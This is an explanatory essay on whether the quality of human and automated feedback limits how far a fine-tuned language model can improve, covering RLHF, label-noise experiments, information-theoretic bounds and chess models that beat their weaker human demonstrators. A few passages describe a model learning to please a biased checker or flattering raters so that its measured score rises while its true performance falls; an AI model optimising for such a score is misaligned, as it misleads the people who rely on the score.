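# Does the quality of feedback limit how far a fine-tuned model can improve beyond its training data?

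## What it means to improve beyond the training data

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers first train it to imitate an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. They then fine-tune it to give useful answers, and much of this fine-tuning relies on judgements of the model's own outputs by paid workers, other models or ordinary programs. On one view, the model can become only as good as these judges can recognise. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "better than the training data" means, and it can mean at least four things.

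### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first. The model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probability of the token that in fact came next. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write the quantity that training minimises as

−(1/|D|) · Σ over texts x in D · Σ over positions t · log π(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t),

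where D is the collection of texts and π is the probability that the model gives. Driving this number down amounts to making the model's distribution over texts match the distribution it learned from, mistakes included. If a third of the writers in the data misspell a word, a perfectly trained model misspells it a third of the time. A developer can change that afterwards through the sampling temperature, a setting that at 1 makes the model follow its learned probabilities and at lower values makes it favour the likeliest token. At a low temperature the same model almost always spells the word correctly. The model as it stands after pretraining is the base model.

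Supervised fine-tuning repeats the same calculation on a smaller, chosen set of texts. People or models, called demonstrators, supply good answers to sample requests for the trained model to imitate. Chaudhari and colleagues call this the behaviourist approach. For example, developers who want good summaries show the model good summaries without stating what makes them good.

The third method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Here people act as evaluators, who judge outputs instead of producing them. An evaluator sees two answers to the same request and marks the one she prefers. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

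P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either one, but if answer A leads by 2 points, the evaluator picks it about 88% of the time. Next, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This method is attractive because nobody has to write a formula for, say, what makes a reply funny. But Chaudhari and colleagues point out that it assumes that a numerical score can express what the user wants and that a machine-learning model can approximate that score.

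In the fourth method, a checker, often a simple program, accepts or rejects the model's answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the general procedure. The model receives a question, writes out some reasoning and then an answer, and receives a reward that depends on the answer, for instance on whether it is correct or matches a reference answer. Training maximises the expected reward and requires no demonstrations of the reasoning.

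Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train a model to reproduce someone else's outputs. In RLHF and training with a checker, the model generates its own outputs, and the feedback signal (comparisons, scores or accept/reject decisions) only evaluates them. These two methods can therefore reward an answer that no demonstrator wrote.

### Four standards a model might exceed

Suppose a hospital trains a model on diagnoses written by a thousand doctors, then asks a panel of senior doctors to compare the model's answers in pairs.

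The lowest standard is to do better than the average doctor. A model trained on doctors' answers can meet it when the doctors make different mistakes and the model gives the most common answer, because the individual mistakes then cancel out. A higher standard is to do better than the best single doctor, and a model can meet that by imitation too. The best cardiologist is seldom the best dermatologist, so a model that learned from both could outscore every doctor across the whole range of cases, even if each of its answers was one that some doctor could have given.

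The panel brings in two further standards: the best diagnosis its members could write themselves, and what they can recognise as better when they see it. Feedback would limit the model to the first standard only if judges could not reward work better than their own, which is hard to believe because people often recognise better work than they can produce. A limit at the second standard is more plausible. When two diagnoses look equally good to the panel, its choices are random and carry no information about which is right. When the panel reliably prefers the worse one, training pushes the model towards it. The formal argument that feedback sets a limit concerns this second standard, so evidence that a model has beaten its demonstrators, or even its evaluators, at writing diagnoses does not refute it.

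All four are standards of final performance. The true score is the model's performance on the task itself, as opposed to its performance as measured by the feedback signal. The ceiling is the highest true score that training on a given signal can reach, however much data and optimisation go into it. How fast the model reaches the ceiling is a separate matter. For example, if labellers answer yes-or-no questions, err independently and are each right 90% of the time, a majority of five gives the right answer 99% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, the same reliability takes about 130 labellers, or 26 times as many, but the ceiling is the same.

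A feedback signal can also be exact and still teach the model nothing. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* describes this problem for one reward that depends on the probability the model gives to the reference answer. If that probability starts out near zero, the model doesn't learn, even though the reference answer is correct, because its starting ability is too low.

### Random and systematic error

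The labellers in the last example made only random errors, which vary independently from one judgement to the next, so averaging removes them. Real labellers also make systematic errors, which recur across judgements and remain however many are averaged.

Majority voting reduces independent errors but not shared ones. For example, a group of labellers answers yes-or-no questions. On 20% of the questions, they all share a misconception and give the same wrong answer. On the remaining 80%, each labeller is independently right 75% of the time, so each is right on 60% of all questions (0.8 × 0.75). A majority vote of three labellers raises accuracy to 67.5%, five to about 72%, and eleven to about 77%. With more labellers, the vote becomes almost perfect on the questions without the shared misconception, and total accuracy approaches 80%. It never passes 80%, because every added labeller gives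 the same wrong answer to the other questions.

A model that learns the most common answer to each question reaches the same result. It beats every one of its labellers by 20 percentage points, but its accuracy still has a ceiling. A model that had only learned to reproduce the labels would score 60% when sampled at temperature 1, like the labellers. A developer couldn't detect the ceiling from the data alone, because this model would score 100% when graded against the labellers' majority answers, and a model that answered correctly where the labellers share the misconception would score lower.

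An experiment with real images supports the optimistic half of the example. *Who Said What* (2017) trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which has 60,000 training images. With correct labels, the best network misread 1.01% of the test images. When each label had a one-half chance of being changed to a wrong digit, the test error rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%. The labels were corrupted once, before training, so the network could not average over several labels for the same image and had to average over similar images instead. This can work even with 80% of the labels wrong, because the correct digit is still the most common label for each kind of image. If the errors are spread evenly, the correct digit appears on 20% of the images of a given kind, and each of the nine wrong digits appears on only about 9%.

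The researchers concluded that the teacher's accuracy does not limit the network "provided the teacher's errors are random". Systematic errors can limit it. A teacher who labels every 4 as a 9 and every other digit correctly is wrong on about a tenth of the images. A network that learned those labels faithfully would misread about a tenth of the test set, which is worse than the network whose teacher was wrong four times out of five. The error rate of the feedback alone is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the network can become.

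### Recognising and producing

A person who cannot recall a former colleague's name may recognise it at once in a list. The generation–verification gap is how much better a person or model is at recognising a good output than at producing one. This gap is why the evaluator's two standards in the hospital produce different results.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap between recognising a good answer and producing one. The first is factual, as when someone can't recall a name but recognises it on hearing it. The second is computational, as with large Sudoku grids, where checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. Computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that this difference is unavoidable for some problems. The third is aesthetic, as when people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but can't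 write it themselves.

Measuring the gap takes some care, since anyone can score 50% on true-or-false questions by guessing. For facts, Davidson and colleagues measure production as the probability that the model gives the right answer, and recognition as

(1 − α) · P(accepts a true statement) + α · P(rejects a false one) − max(α, 1 − α),

where α is the share of false statements among those put to the model. The last term subtracts what a judge would earn by always giving the commoner verdict. If one statement in ten is false, a useful judge has to be right more than 90% of the time. The choice of false statements matters as well: it is easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". An evaluator's power of recognition is thus not a fixed quantity. It depends on how plausible the wrong answers are, and a better model may well make more plausible mistakes.

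To see where the factual gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a nonexistent disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of them. All eight learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated only the new version and still accepted the old one as true. So a model used as a judge may recognise more facts than it can state and still make consistent errors.

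A language model can judge answers accurately while remaining almost unable to produce correct ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for language models that score an answer by how much training has raised its probability. Such a model can accurately distinguish right answers from wrong ones even if training raises the probability of the right answers by no more than a constant factor. For example, raising a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion can be enough to rank it above the wrong answers, but the model will still almost never write it.

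The gap may also explain why RLHF can work better when human comparisons are used to train a reward model than when the language model is trained on them directly, even though the reward model cannot add information to the comparisons and can only lose some. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two routes end at the same model under idealised conditions. They then tried both on a summarisation task, with the same comparisons, starting model and learning algorithm. For the indirect route, they trained a reward model, drew 25 summaries per request, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new comparison. The indirect route produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. It even improved a model that had already trained directly on the same comparisons, with no further human judgements.

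Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging summaries is a simpler skill than writing them, so the reward model learns it from fewer examples, and later training only has to search among models that a simple judge would rate highly. They found that a reward model much smaller than the writing model chose the best of several summaries about as well as one as large as the writing model. They also nearly tripled the number of requests the model practised on and saw almost no gain, which counts against the rival idea that extra practice alone explains the advantage. They claim only that their hypothesis has the least evidence against it of those they examined, and their tests cover one task. If they are right, using a reward model helps the writing model learn more from a limited number of comparisons, but it would not correct a systematic error in them.

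### An early form of the question

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) collects a series of forum posts, begun in 2020, on how fast language models would improve if developers made them larger. Under the first post, a reader asked how a larger model trained on human data could become more intelligent than the people who produced the data. Someone replied that such a model is like an image classifier trained on human labels. They argued that the classifier can be cheaper than people, and more consistent because human errors are uncorrelated and the answer most people would pick can be better than a random person's, but that it cannot become vastly better than people at classifying.

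This is the majority vote from the worked example, and it depends on people's errors being uncorrelated. Where people share a misconception, the classifier shares it too. But the commenter also suggested how a model might get past this limit. No person could predict every next word on the internet, so a model that did it very well would already have some superhuman ability, perhaps one that never shows while it imitates people. Fine-tuning in the style of reinforcement learning might then teach the model to use that ability in ways that people would not. On this view, the ability comes from the base model, and feedback only has to draw it out.

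The reply did not specify who would supply the feedback or how good it would have to be. Elsewhere in the thread, one participant proposed that for machine learning "it's sufficient that we can recognise the exact thing that we want", even if nobody knows the steps to get there. Another participant doubted that people can do even this outside narrow tasks, because they often do not know what they mean by an instruction until an unusual case forces them to decide.

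## The argument that feedback sets the limit

If people cannot always recognise what they want, their ratings will miss some of it, and training may be unable to recover what is missing. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an expert who rates a model's advice before anyone has followed it can judge only by what she expects to happen. Relying on such ratings, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the model cannot discover a better strategy that its raters undervalue. They give no proof, but a precise version of the claim can be proved using information theory.

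### Two truths with the same label

Suppose raters assess two drugs, each with an independent 50% chance of working. Drug A acts within a week, so the raters approve it only if it works. Drug B takes ten years to show an effect, and the raters approve it whether or not it works. A model that learns from these labels can be right about A but has to guess about B, so on average at most 75% of its verdicts are right, however many of these labels it is trained on.

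The general rule is the data-processing inequality:

I(Y*; Θ) ≤ I(Y*; S).

Y* is the truth the model is supposed to learn, here the facts about both drugs. S is the human signal, and Θ (theta) is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The truth about the drugs amounts to two bits and the labels carry one of them, so the trained model can contain at most one bit of that truth. The inequality holds for any learning algorithm, provided the truth can affect the model only through the signal. Adding raters can average out random mistakes about drug A, but it can't supply information about drug B.

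The signal S has to include everything the raters reveal, which can be more than their labels. In an example from *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a teacher corrects one of two displayed items. The correct labels are the same under both possible truths, but she corrects the first item under one truth and the second under the other. Her choice of item therefore gives the learner one bit of information that the labels don't. This works only if the learner knows which item she would correct under each truth, and the paper does not present the example as a model of how people normally behave.

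### A proposed floor on error

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, tries to turn this reasoning into a general theory of human-supervised learning. The theory compares a model's true risk, which is its average error against the right answers, with its human risk, which is its average error against the human signals. The main theorem has three assumptions:

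1. All information about the right answers reaches the model through human signals.
2. With enough data, training finds a model with the lowest possible human risk.
3. Every model with the lowest human risk has a true risk at least γ above the lowest achievable, where γ is greater than zero.

According to the theorem, the trained model's true risk stays at least γ above the lowest achievable, however much data it is trained on. This follows almost immediately from the last two assumptions, which are that training leads to a model with the lowest human risk and that all such models fall short by γ. The proof never uses the assumption about information. The theorem therefore restates the assumption that the best model by human standards does not have the lowest true risk, which is the point in dispute. It does not establish that human feedback imposes a floor on error.

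That assumption can be false even when the feedback is very poor. Half the labels in the handwritten digit experiment were wrong, yet the network that best predicts such labels is also the one that best recognises digits.

Rodriguez Dominguez divides the floor into three parts: noise, distorted preferences, and compression, which is the loss from reducing a judgement to a coarse label. Suppose an essay's true quality is 7.3. A rater who gives whole marks rounds this to 7, adds half a mark because she likes long essays, and wavers by a mark either way from day to day. Over many such marks, the noise averages out and the mean is 7.5. Rounding lowers the mark by 0.3 and her preference raises it by 0.5, so the remaining error is only 0.2. The three parts therefore need not sum to the floor, although the paper adds them, and with unlimited data independent noise may contribute nothing.

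Other results in the paper are sounder, because they derive the floor from missing information. If two truths produce the same human signal, and the first has probability p, no learner can have an error rate below the smaller of p and 1 − p on that question. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a similar bound for feedback of limited capacity. In its simplest form, with M equally likely targets and feedback that carries C bits,

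error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possible targets and 4 bits of feedback, the model picks the wrong target at least half the time. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the bound. But the bound assumes only one feedback signal per target. If people answer several different questions about the same target, the answers together can carry far more than 4 bits, just as twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one object among a million. More feedback fails to help only when every answer leaves out the same information, as with drug B.

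Rodriguez Dominguez also offers a theorem about RLHF, which treats human approval of a behaviour as its true value plus a bias. According to the theorem, if the bias differs between behaviours, training for approval must sacrifice some true value. This is false. Suppose three answers have true values of 1, 2 and 3, and raters exaggerate their quality by 0, 0.5 and 1. The scores are then 1, 2.5 and 4, so the best answer still scores highest. The bias does harm only if it changes which answer scores highest. If raters instead add 1.5 to the second answer because it flatters them, and nothing to the third, the second scores 3.5 and beats the third, which scores 3.

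### Signals from outside

In Rodriguez Dominguez's theory, adding a signal that carries information people did not supply, such as the result of running a piece of code, can lower the floor. If the new signal fully determines the right answer, the floor disappears. For drug B, the signal could be a record of which patients were alive after ten years.

Silver and Sutton propose a similar remedy, which they call grounded rewards. These are signals from the consequences of the model's actions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's resting heart rate. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts, because that person has eaten the cake, but an expert's rating of the recipe alone does not. On this view, people can supply the missing information as long as they judge results instead of proposals.

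Rodriguez Dominguez's experiments give the theory little support. The main ones used three small reward models trained on pairs of answers that people had compared. Each reward model's scores were then mixed with those of TinyLlama, a small language model whose scores reflected the probability it assigned to each answer. The table shows how often the scores picked the answer people had preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

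| Reward model | 1,000 pairs: human signal only | 1,000 pairs: best mixture | 8,000 pairs: human signal only | 8,000 pairs: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9% | 45.8% | 42.9% | 42.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% | 44.0% | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 42.8% |

Every figure is worse than guessing. Reversing all of BERT-tiny's choices would have raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 60.1%, which suggests a fault in the set-up more than a limit of human judgement. Flipping 40% of its training labels lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point, so it had apparently learned little from the labels. Mixing in the second signal made all three models slightly worse at 8,000 pairs, although the paper reports that the mixture matched or beat human signals at every scale. A test scored against human preferences also cannot show how far those preferences are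 from the truth.

A further experiment tested how often a human-style reward model could identify the correct one of two solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. It chose correctly 69.6% of the time, and mixing its score equally with an outside signal raised this to 98.3%. But the outside signal was whether a solution matched the answer key, which was also the experiment's test of correctness. On programming problems, the same kind of signal was right every time when used alone, but mixing it equally with the reward model's score left the model's accuracy unchanged at 48.1%. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to how the two scores were rescaled.

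### What else reaches the model

A language model already knows a great deal when fine-tuning begins, so the inequality applies to it only if the human signal S includes the pretraining data as well as the feedback. Otherwise, the model can have information about the truth that S leaves out. For example, the pretraining texts might include a hospital's ten-year death records, which would give the model information about drug B that no rater had. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* makes the general point that a calculation of this kind has to include any other information the learner has about the truth.

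Rodriguez Dominguez takes the wider view and counts curated text as human supervision, along with labels and rankings. The inequality then holds, but it sets the limit at everything the texts and feedback together contain, which is far more than any evaluator knows. The claim that a model can become only as good as its judges requires S to exclude curated text, but the mathematics supports the reading that includes it.

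The judges can still do harm. If raters keep rewarding the statement that drug B works, training will push the model to make it, whatever the death records show. Similarly, a model trained against a biased checker can come to reproduce the checker's biases. The true score depends on what the model writes, whereas the inequality limits only what its parameters can contain.

A model also brings its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others when the data fit both. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, explain why every learner needs one. Limited data don't settle unseen cases, and if every possible rule were equally likely, no way of extending the data would be better on average than any other. In the drug example, a learner might assume that chemically similar drugs behave alike. If they do, and drugs similar to B have failed,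 the learner will do better than chance on B without any useful label. The proof about two truths with the same signal does not exclude this, because it shows only that every learner fails in some possible world, which may not be ours.

Inductive bias can also cause a model to make errors. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. When they fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data they gave it.

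In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) obtained better results by changing how the network learned. They gave it positions as continuous numbers instead of dividing space into thousands of separate tokens, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With many, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had, but with only the most recent ones, it represented forces, as in Newton's theory. So the data alone did not determine which rule the network found. However, the researchers already knew Newton's laws when they chose these settings, and anyone looking for an unknown law would not have that knowledge to guide them.

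Mutual information also does not measure what a learner gains by drawing conclusions. The clues of a Sudoku determine its solution, so solving the puzzle adds no information in this sense, even though the solver learns something she did not know. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the data-processing inequality is misleading here because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess likewise determine the best move in every position, but nobody can work out all those moves from the rules in a feasible time.

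Finzi and colleagues also show that a model can learn a method that the process generating its data never used. Their program generated sequences of eight symbols by looking up the probability that each symbol follows another in a complete table. They showed the model the table with some parts missing, followed by the sequence. To predict the sequence well, the model had to use the visible parts of the table and estimate the missing ones from the symbols it had seen so far. Its accuracy matched that of a predictor that does both.

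### Checkers that have to reach a verdict

Limits on computation apply to the source of feedback as well as to the model that learns from it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a system that proposes changes to itself and adopts those that an automatic checker accepts. They prove that if the proposed programs may be of any kind and run for any length of time, no checker can always reach a verdict while accepting every improvement and rejecting every other change.

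The proof uses a simple task in which a program succeeds if it eventually stops and outputs 1. The current program outputs 0, so it fails. The proposed replacement runs the checker on its own code, then outputs 0 if the checker accepts it and 1 if the checker rejects it. The checker has therefore either accepted a failure or rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

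Moser and colleagues rule out several ways around the result. A randomized checker also fails if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. Hiding the checker's code makes the program it misjudges harder to find, but that program still exists. Asking the checker only to pick one improvement from a list, whenever the list contains one, doesn't help either. A checker can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. More usefully, it can require a formal proof that each change is an improvement, in which case it never accepts a bad change but misses infinitely many good ones. The theorems do not cover a checker that consults a person, though this doesn't show that a person would do better.

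These results don't set a ceiling on training. A checker that misses some improvements can still accept others, round after round, and the theorem concerns the worst case, in which a program is built to defeat the checker. Moser and colleagues also show that both guarantees can be restored if the checker considers a fixed number of proposals, runs each for a fixed time, and accepts one that scores higher than the current program within that time. The proof's construction then fails, because a program that runs the whole checker inside itself exceeds the time limit.

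But these guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first program solves all of them but exceeds the time limit on each. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes the program solve one task within the limit and fail another at any speed, so the measured score rises to 1 while the true score falls to 9. Four more updates of the same kind bring both scores to 5. The checker accepted all five updates, although each made the program worse. This decline involved no attempt to deceive the checker. It came from a systematic error, since the time limit made the checker count every slow success as a failure. Repeating the test under the same limit would never reveal this error, but a test with a longer limit would. The example shows that such a decline is possible, not how often training produces one.

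### Can students surpass their teachers?

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the opposing view. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. The piece argues that students can surpass their teachers. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played far better than its programmers by doing some of the same things they did, such as considering how a game might continue, but faster and more accurately. A model could likewise learn general reasoning skills from people and apply them with fewer mistakes. AlphaGo learned partly from human games of Go and went on to beat the best human players.

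The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws of their motion. Suppose a model has read only texts written up to 1601, none of them by or about Brahe, and must predict the next position of Mars that he will write down. Training rewards whatever helps the model work out how planets move, even though Brahe could not have explained it. So training a model only to predict what people write can reward it for learning things that the writers did not know.

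This is a good reply to the claim that imitation can never exceed the people imitated. It doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the missing information came from Mars. Brahe's journal contained it even though he didn't understand it, as the hospital's records did for drug B. However, the supplement treats whether current designs and data are sufficient as a separate question, and cites the finding that models trained on orbits fail to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can predict a planet's position well without having found the law behind it.

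The reply does not deal with feedback, either. Suppose astronomers in 1601 had fine-tuned the model by choosing between its explanations of how Mars moves. Many of them believed the Sun went round the Earth, and they might well have chosen an explanation that matched this belief over a correct one. Training would then have taught the model to give the wrong explanation, even if it had worked out the right one. If they had instead scored its predictions against where Mars appeared the next night, their beliefs about the Sun would have mattered much less.

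## Chess models trained on the games of weaker players

Chess is a convenient test of whether a model can surpass the people it imitates, because players have ratings and a strong chess program can judge every move. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes three models trained on the games of weak players. The models received no feedback on their own play, yet two of them played better than anyone whose games they had learned from.

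### Why faithful imitation earns only the average

Zhang and colleagues call this result transcendence. A model achieves it when its average reward is higher than that of its best demonstrator:

R(model) > max over demonstrators i of R(i).

R is the average reward over a set of test positions. In chess, the reward for a move might be the chance of winning after it. The definition assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit it exactly, so the result depends only on how the demonstrators play.

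Under these assumptions, a model that copies its demonstrators exactly can't transcend them. Suppose three players contribute the same number of moves in every position, and they find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. Copying them amounts to picking one of the three at random before each move, so the model finds the best move 40% of the time. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the best player always does at least as well as the model.

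The proof assumes that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position, and that the model samples at temperature 1, so it follows its learned probabilities. If either assumption fails, the model may be able to beat its best demonstrator.

### How a low temperature acts as a vote

A hypothetical player faces a position with ten legal moves, one of which is best. Half the time he plays the best move, and half the time he picks one of the ten at random. He therefore plays the best move with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and each of the other nine with probability 0.05. A model that imitates him perfectly, sampled at temperature 1, also plays the best move 55% of the time.

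At a temperature of τ, the usual rule is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's probability becomes

0.55² / (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.93,

and at 0.25 it is above 0.999. The model now plays almost perfectly in this position, although its only teacher made the wrong move 45% of the time. The data already showed which move was best, because the player chose it eleven times as often as any other.

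When a model is trained on many players, sampling at a very low temperature selects the move that the most players would make, so it acts as a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that this produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the likeliest move beats the best demonstrator. This can happen with a single player who errs at random, or with a group whose members are good at different things. If one player is perfect in openings and random in endgames, and a second is the reverse, the best move in any position with ten legal moves has an average probability of 0.55 across the two players. Low-temperature sampling therefore picks the best move in both phases, while each player moves at random in one of them.

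The vote can also make play worse. Suppose 45% of players make the same blunder, 40% find the best move, and the rest choose various other moves. A model that imitates them finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, but at a very low temperature it always plays the blunder. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, notes that even when errors are independent, a majority vote helps only if individuals do better than chance.

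### Earlier experiments with wrong labels

The same arithmetic explains the handwritten digit experiment, in which a network learned well from mostly wrong labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested even noisier labels in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each one. With 100 added, about 11 labels in every 101 were correct, compared with about 10 if all the labels had been random. The best network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was about 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

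These networks needed more data as the noise increased. Reaching 90% accuracy on the digits took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Noise of this kind slows learning but doesn't necessarily lower the accuracy a network can eventually reach.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that when errors are spread evenly across K classes and data is unlimited, suitable networks can reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, where the correct label is only as common as each wrong one.

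### Three models and their ratings

Each chess model was a transformer with 50 million parameters, which is small for a language model. The training games came from Lichess, a free chess website, which recorded about a billion games between January and October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models read the games as text, one character at a time, and learned to predict the next character. Zhang and colleagues did not give them the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The text included the result of each game, but the training did not reward winning moves.

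To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its levels. They had first rated those levels on Lichess by playing them against bots with known ratings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. On a standard rating scale, a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93% of the points. The ratings of the Stockfish levels were uncertain by about 50 points, too little to explain a 450-point gain. The gain appeared only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

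The researchers then examined 100 games that the first model played against Stockfish's lowest level. In every position, they compared the model's moves at different temperatures with Stockfish's ranking of the moves. They also used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five | Average chance of winning |
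|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 37.80% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 38.79% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 39.95% |

Even at the lowest temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions, but in some it raised the model's chance of winning by more than five percentage points. This unevenness may explain how an average gain of only about two percentage points could add hundreds of rating points. In one position that Zhang and colleagues show, only one rook move avoided a heavy loss of material, and the model settled on it as the temperature fell.

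A few such positions can decide a game. The games lasted about 38 moves on average. A player who blunders on 5% of moves has a 14% chance of getting through 38 moves without a blunder. If the blunder rate falls to 2%, that chance rises to 46%.

So the models improved mainly by making fewer mistakes. In any one position, a vote can only pick a move that players like those in the data already make fairly often, although a whole game of such moves may be better than any of them could play. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts. AlphaGo Zero had information that these models lacked, because it learned Go from the results of games against itself.

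### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, so a vote among such players removes the mistakes. A player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 in this way, and may lack an understanding that others at the same level also lack.

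To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 if everyone makes the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. The half-random player in the earlier example would score about 0.73. As predicted, average entropy was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500.

This is weak evidence for the explanation. After about move 16, most positions in the data occur only once, so the measure covers openings, the start of the middle game and some endgames. It also counts all variety alike, so a group that moved entirely at random would score 1, the highest possible, even though a vote among them would not favor the best move. A vote picks the best move only if that move is more common than each wrong one, and entropy doesn't measure that.

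Another possible explanation is that a network of this size that is never shown the board cannot play much above 1500, whatever human games it learns from. That would explain why the two successful models ended at similar ratings even though their caps were 300 points apart. Training larger networks on the same three sets of games would help separate the two explanations.

Most positions are unique, which is also a problem for the idea of a vote, because nobody can count votes in a position that only one pair of players ever reached. For the idea to work, the network has to treat similar positions alike, as the digit classifier did with similar images. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. In a map of the network's internal representations, positions with similar chances of winning tend to lie close together.

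### Mistakes that players share

In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks they trained to predict human moves, each on the games of players in a narrow band of ratings between 1100 and 1999. Every version plays better than the players it learned from. Anderson and colleagues compare the weakest version, Maia 1100, to a committee of players rated 1100, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

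But Maia also shows that many mistakes are predictable and so do not cancel out. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind the project, points out that weak players might have played good moves mixed with random blunders, which nobody could have predicted. Instead, Maia 1100 predicts more than half the moves of players at its own level, and it predicts them better than the moves of players rated 1900. Even when a person makes a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time.

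In those cases, Maia assigns the highest probability to the blunder, so lowering the temperature would make the model more likely to play it. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a tempting but wrong pawn move that players stop making only at a rating of about 1500. This error is systematic, so training on a million more games by players rated 1100 would not correct it.

Shared errors are common outside chess too. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports them among people who label images, judge emotions in video clips and forecast world events. Forecasters who were on the same team and saw each other's forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Those who had merely received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Seeing each other's forecasts was not necessarily the cause, since the teams may not have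 been random. But if writers behave similarly, a hundred articles that draw on one another are less useful to a model than a hundred independent ones.

### Combining what different people know

A model can sometimes avoid a shared misconception if the people who know better write more about the subject. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish it from skill denoising, which is the vote described above, and from skill generalization, in which a model combines facts that no single demonstrator knows all of.

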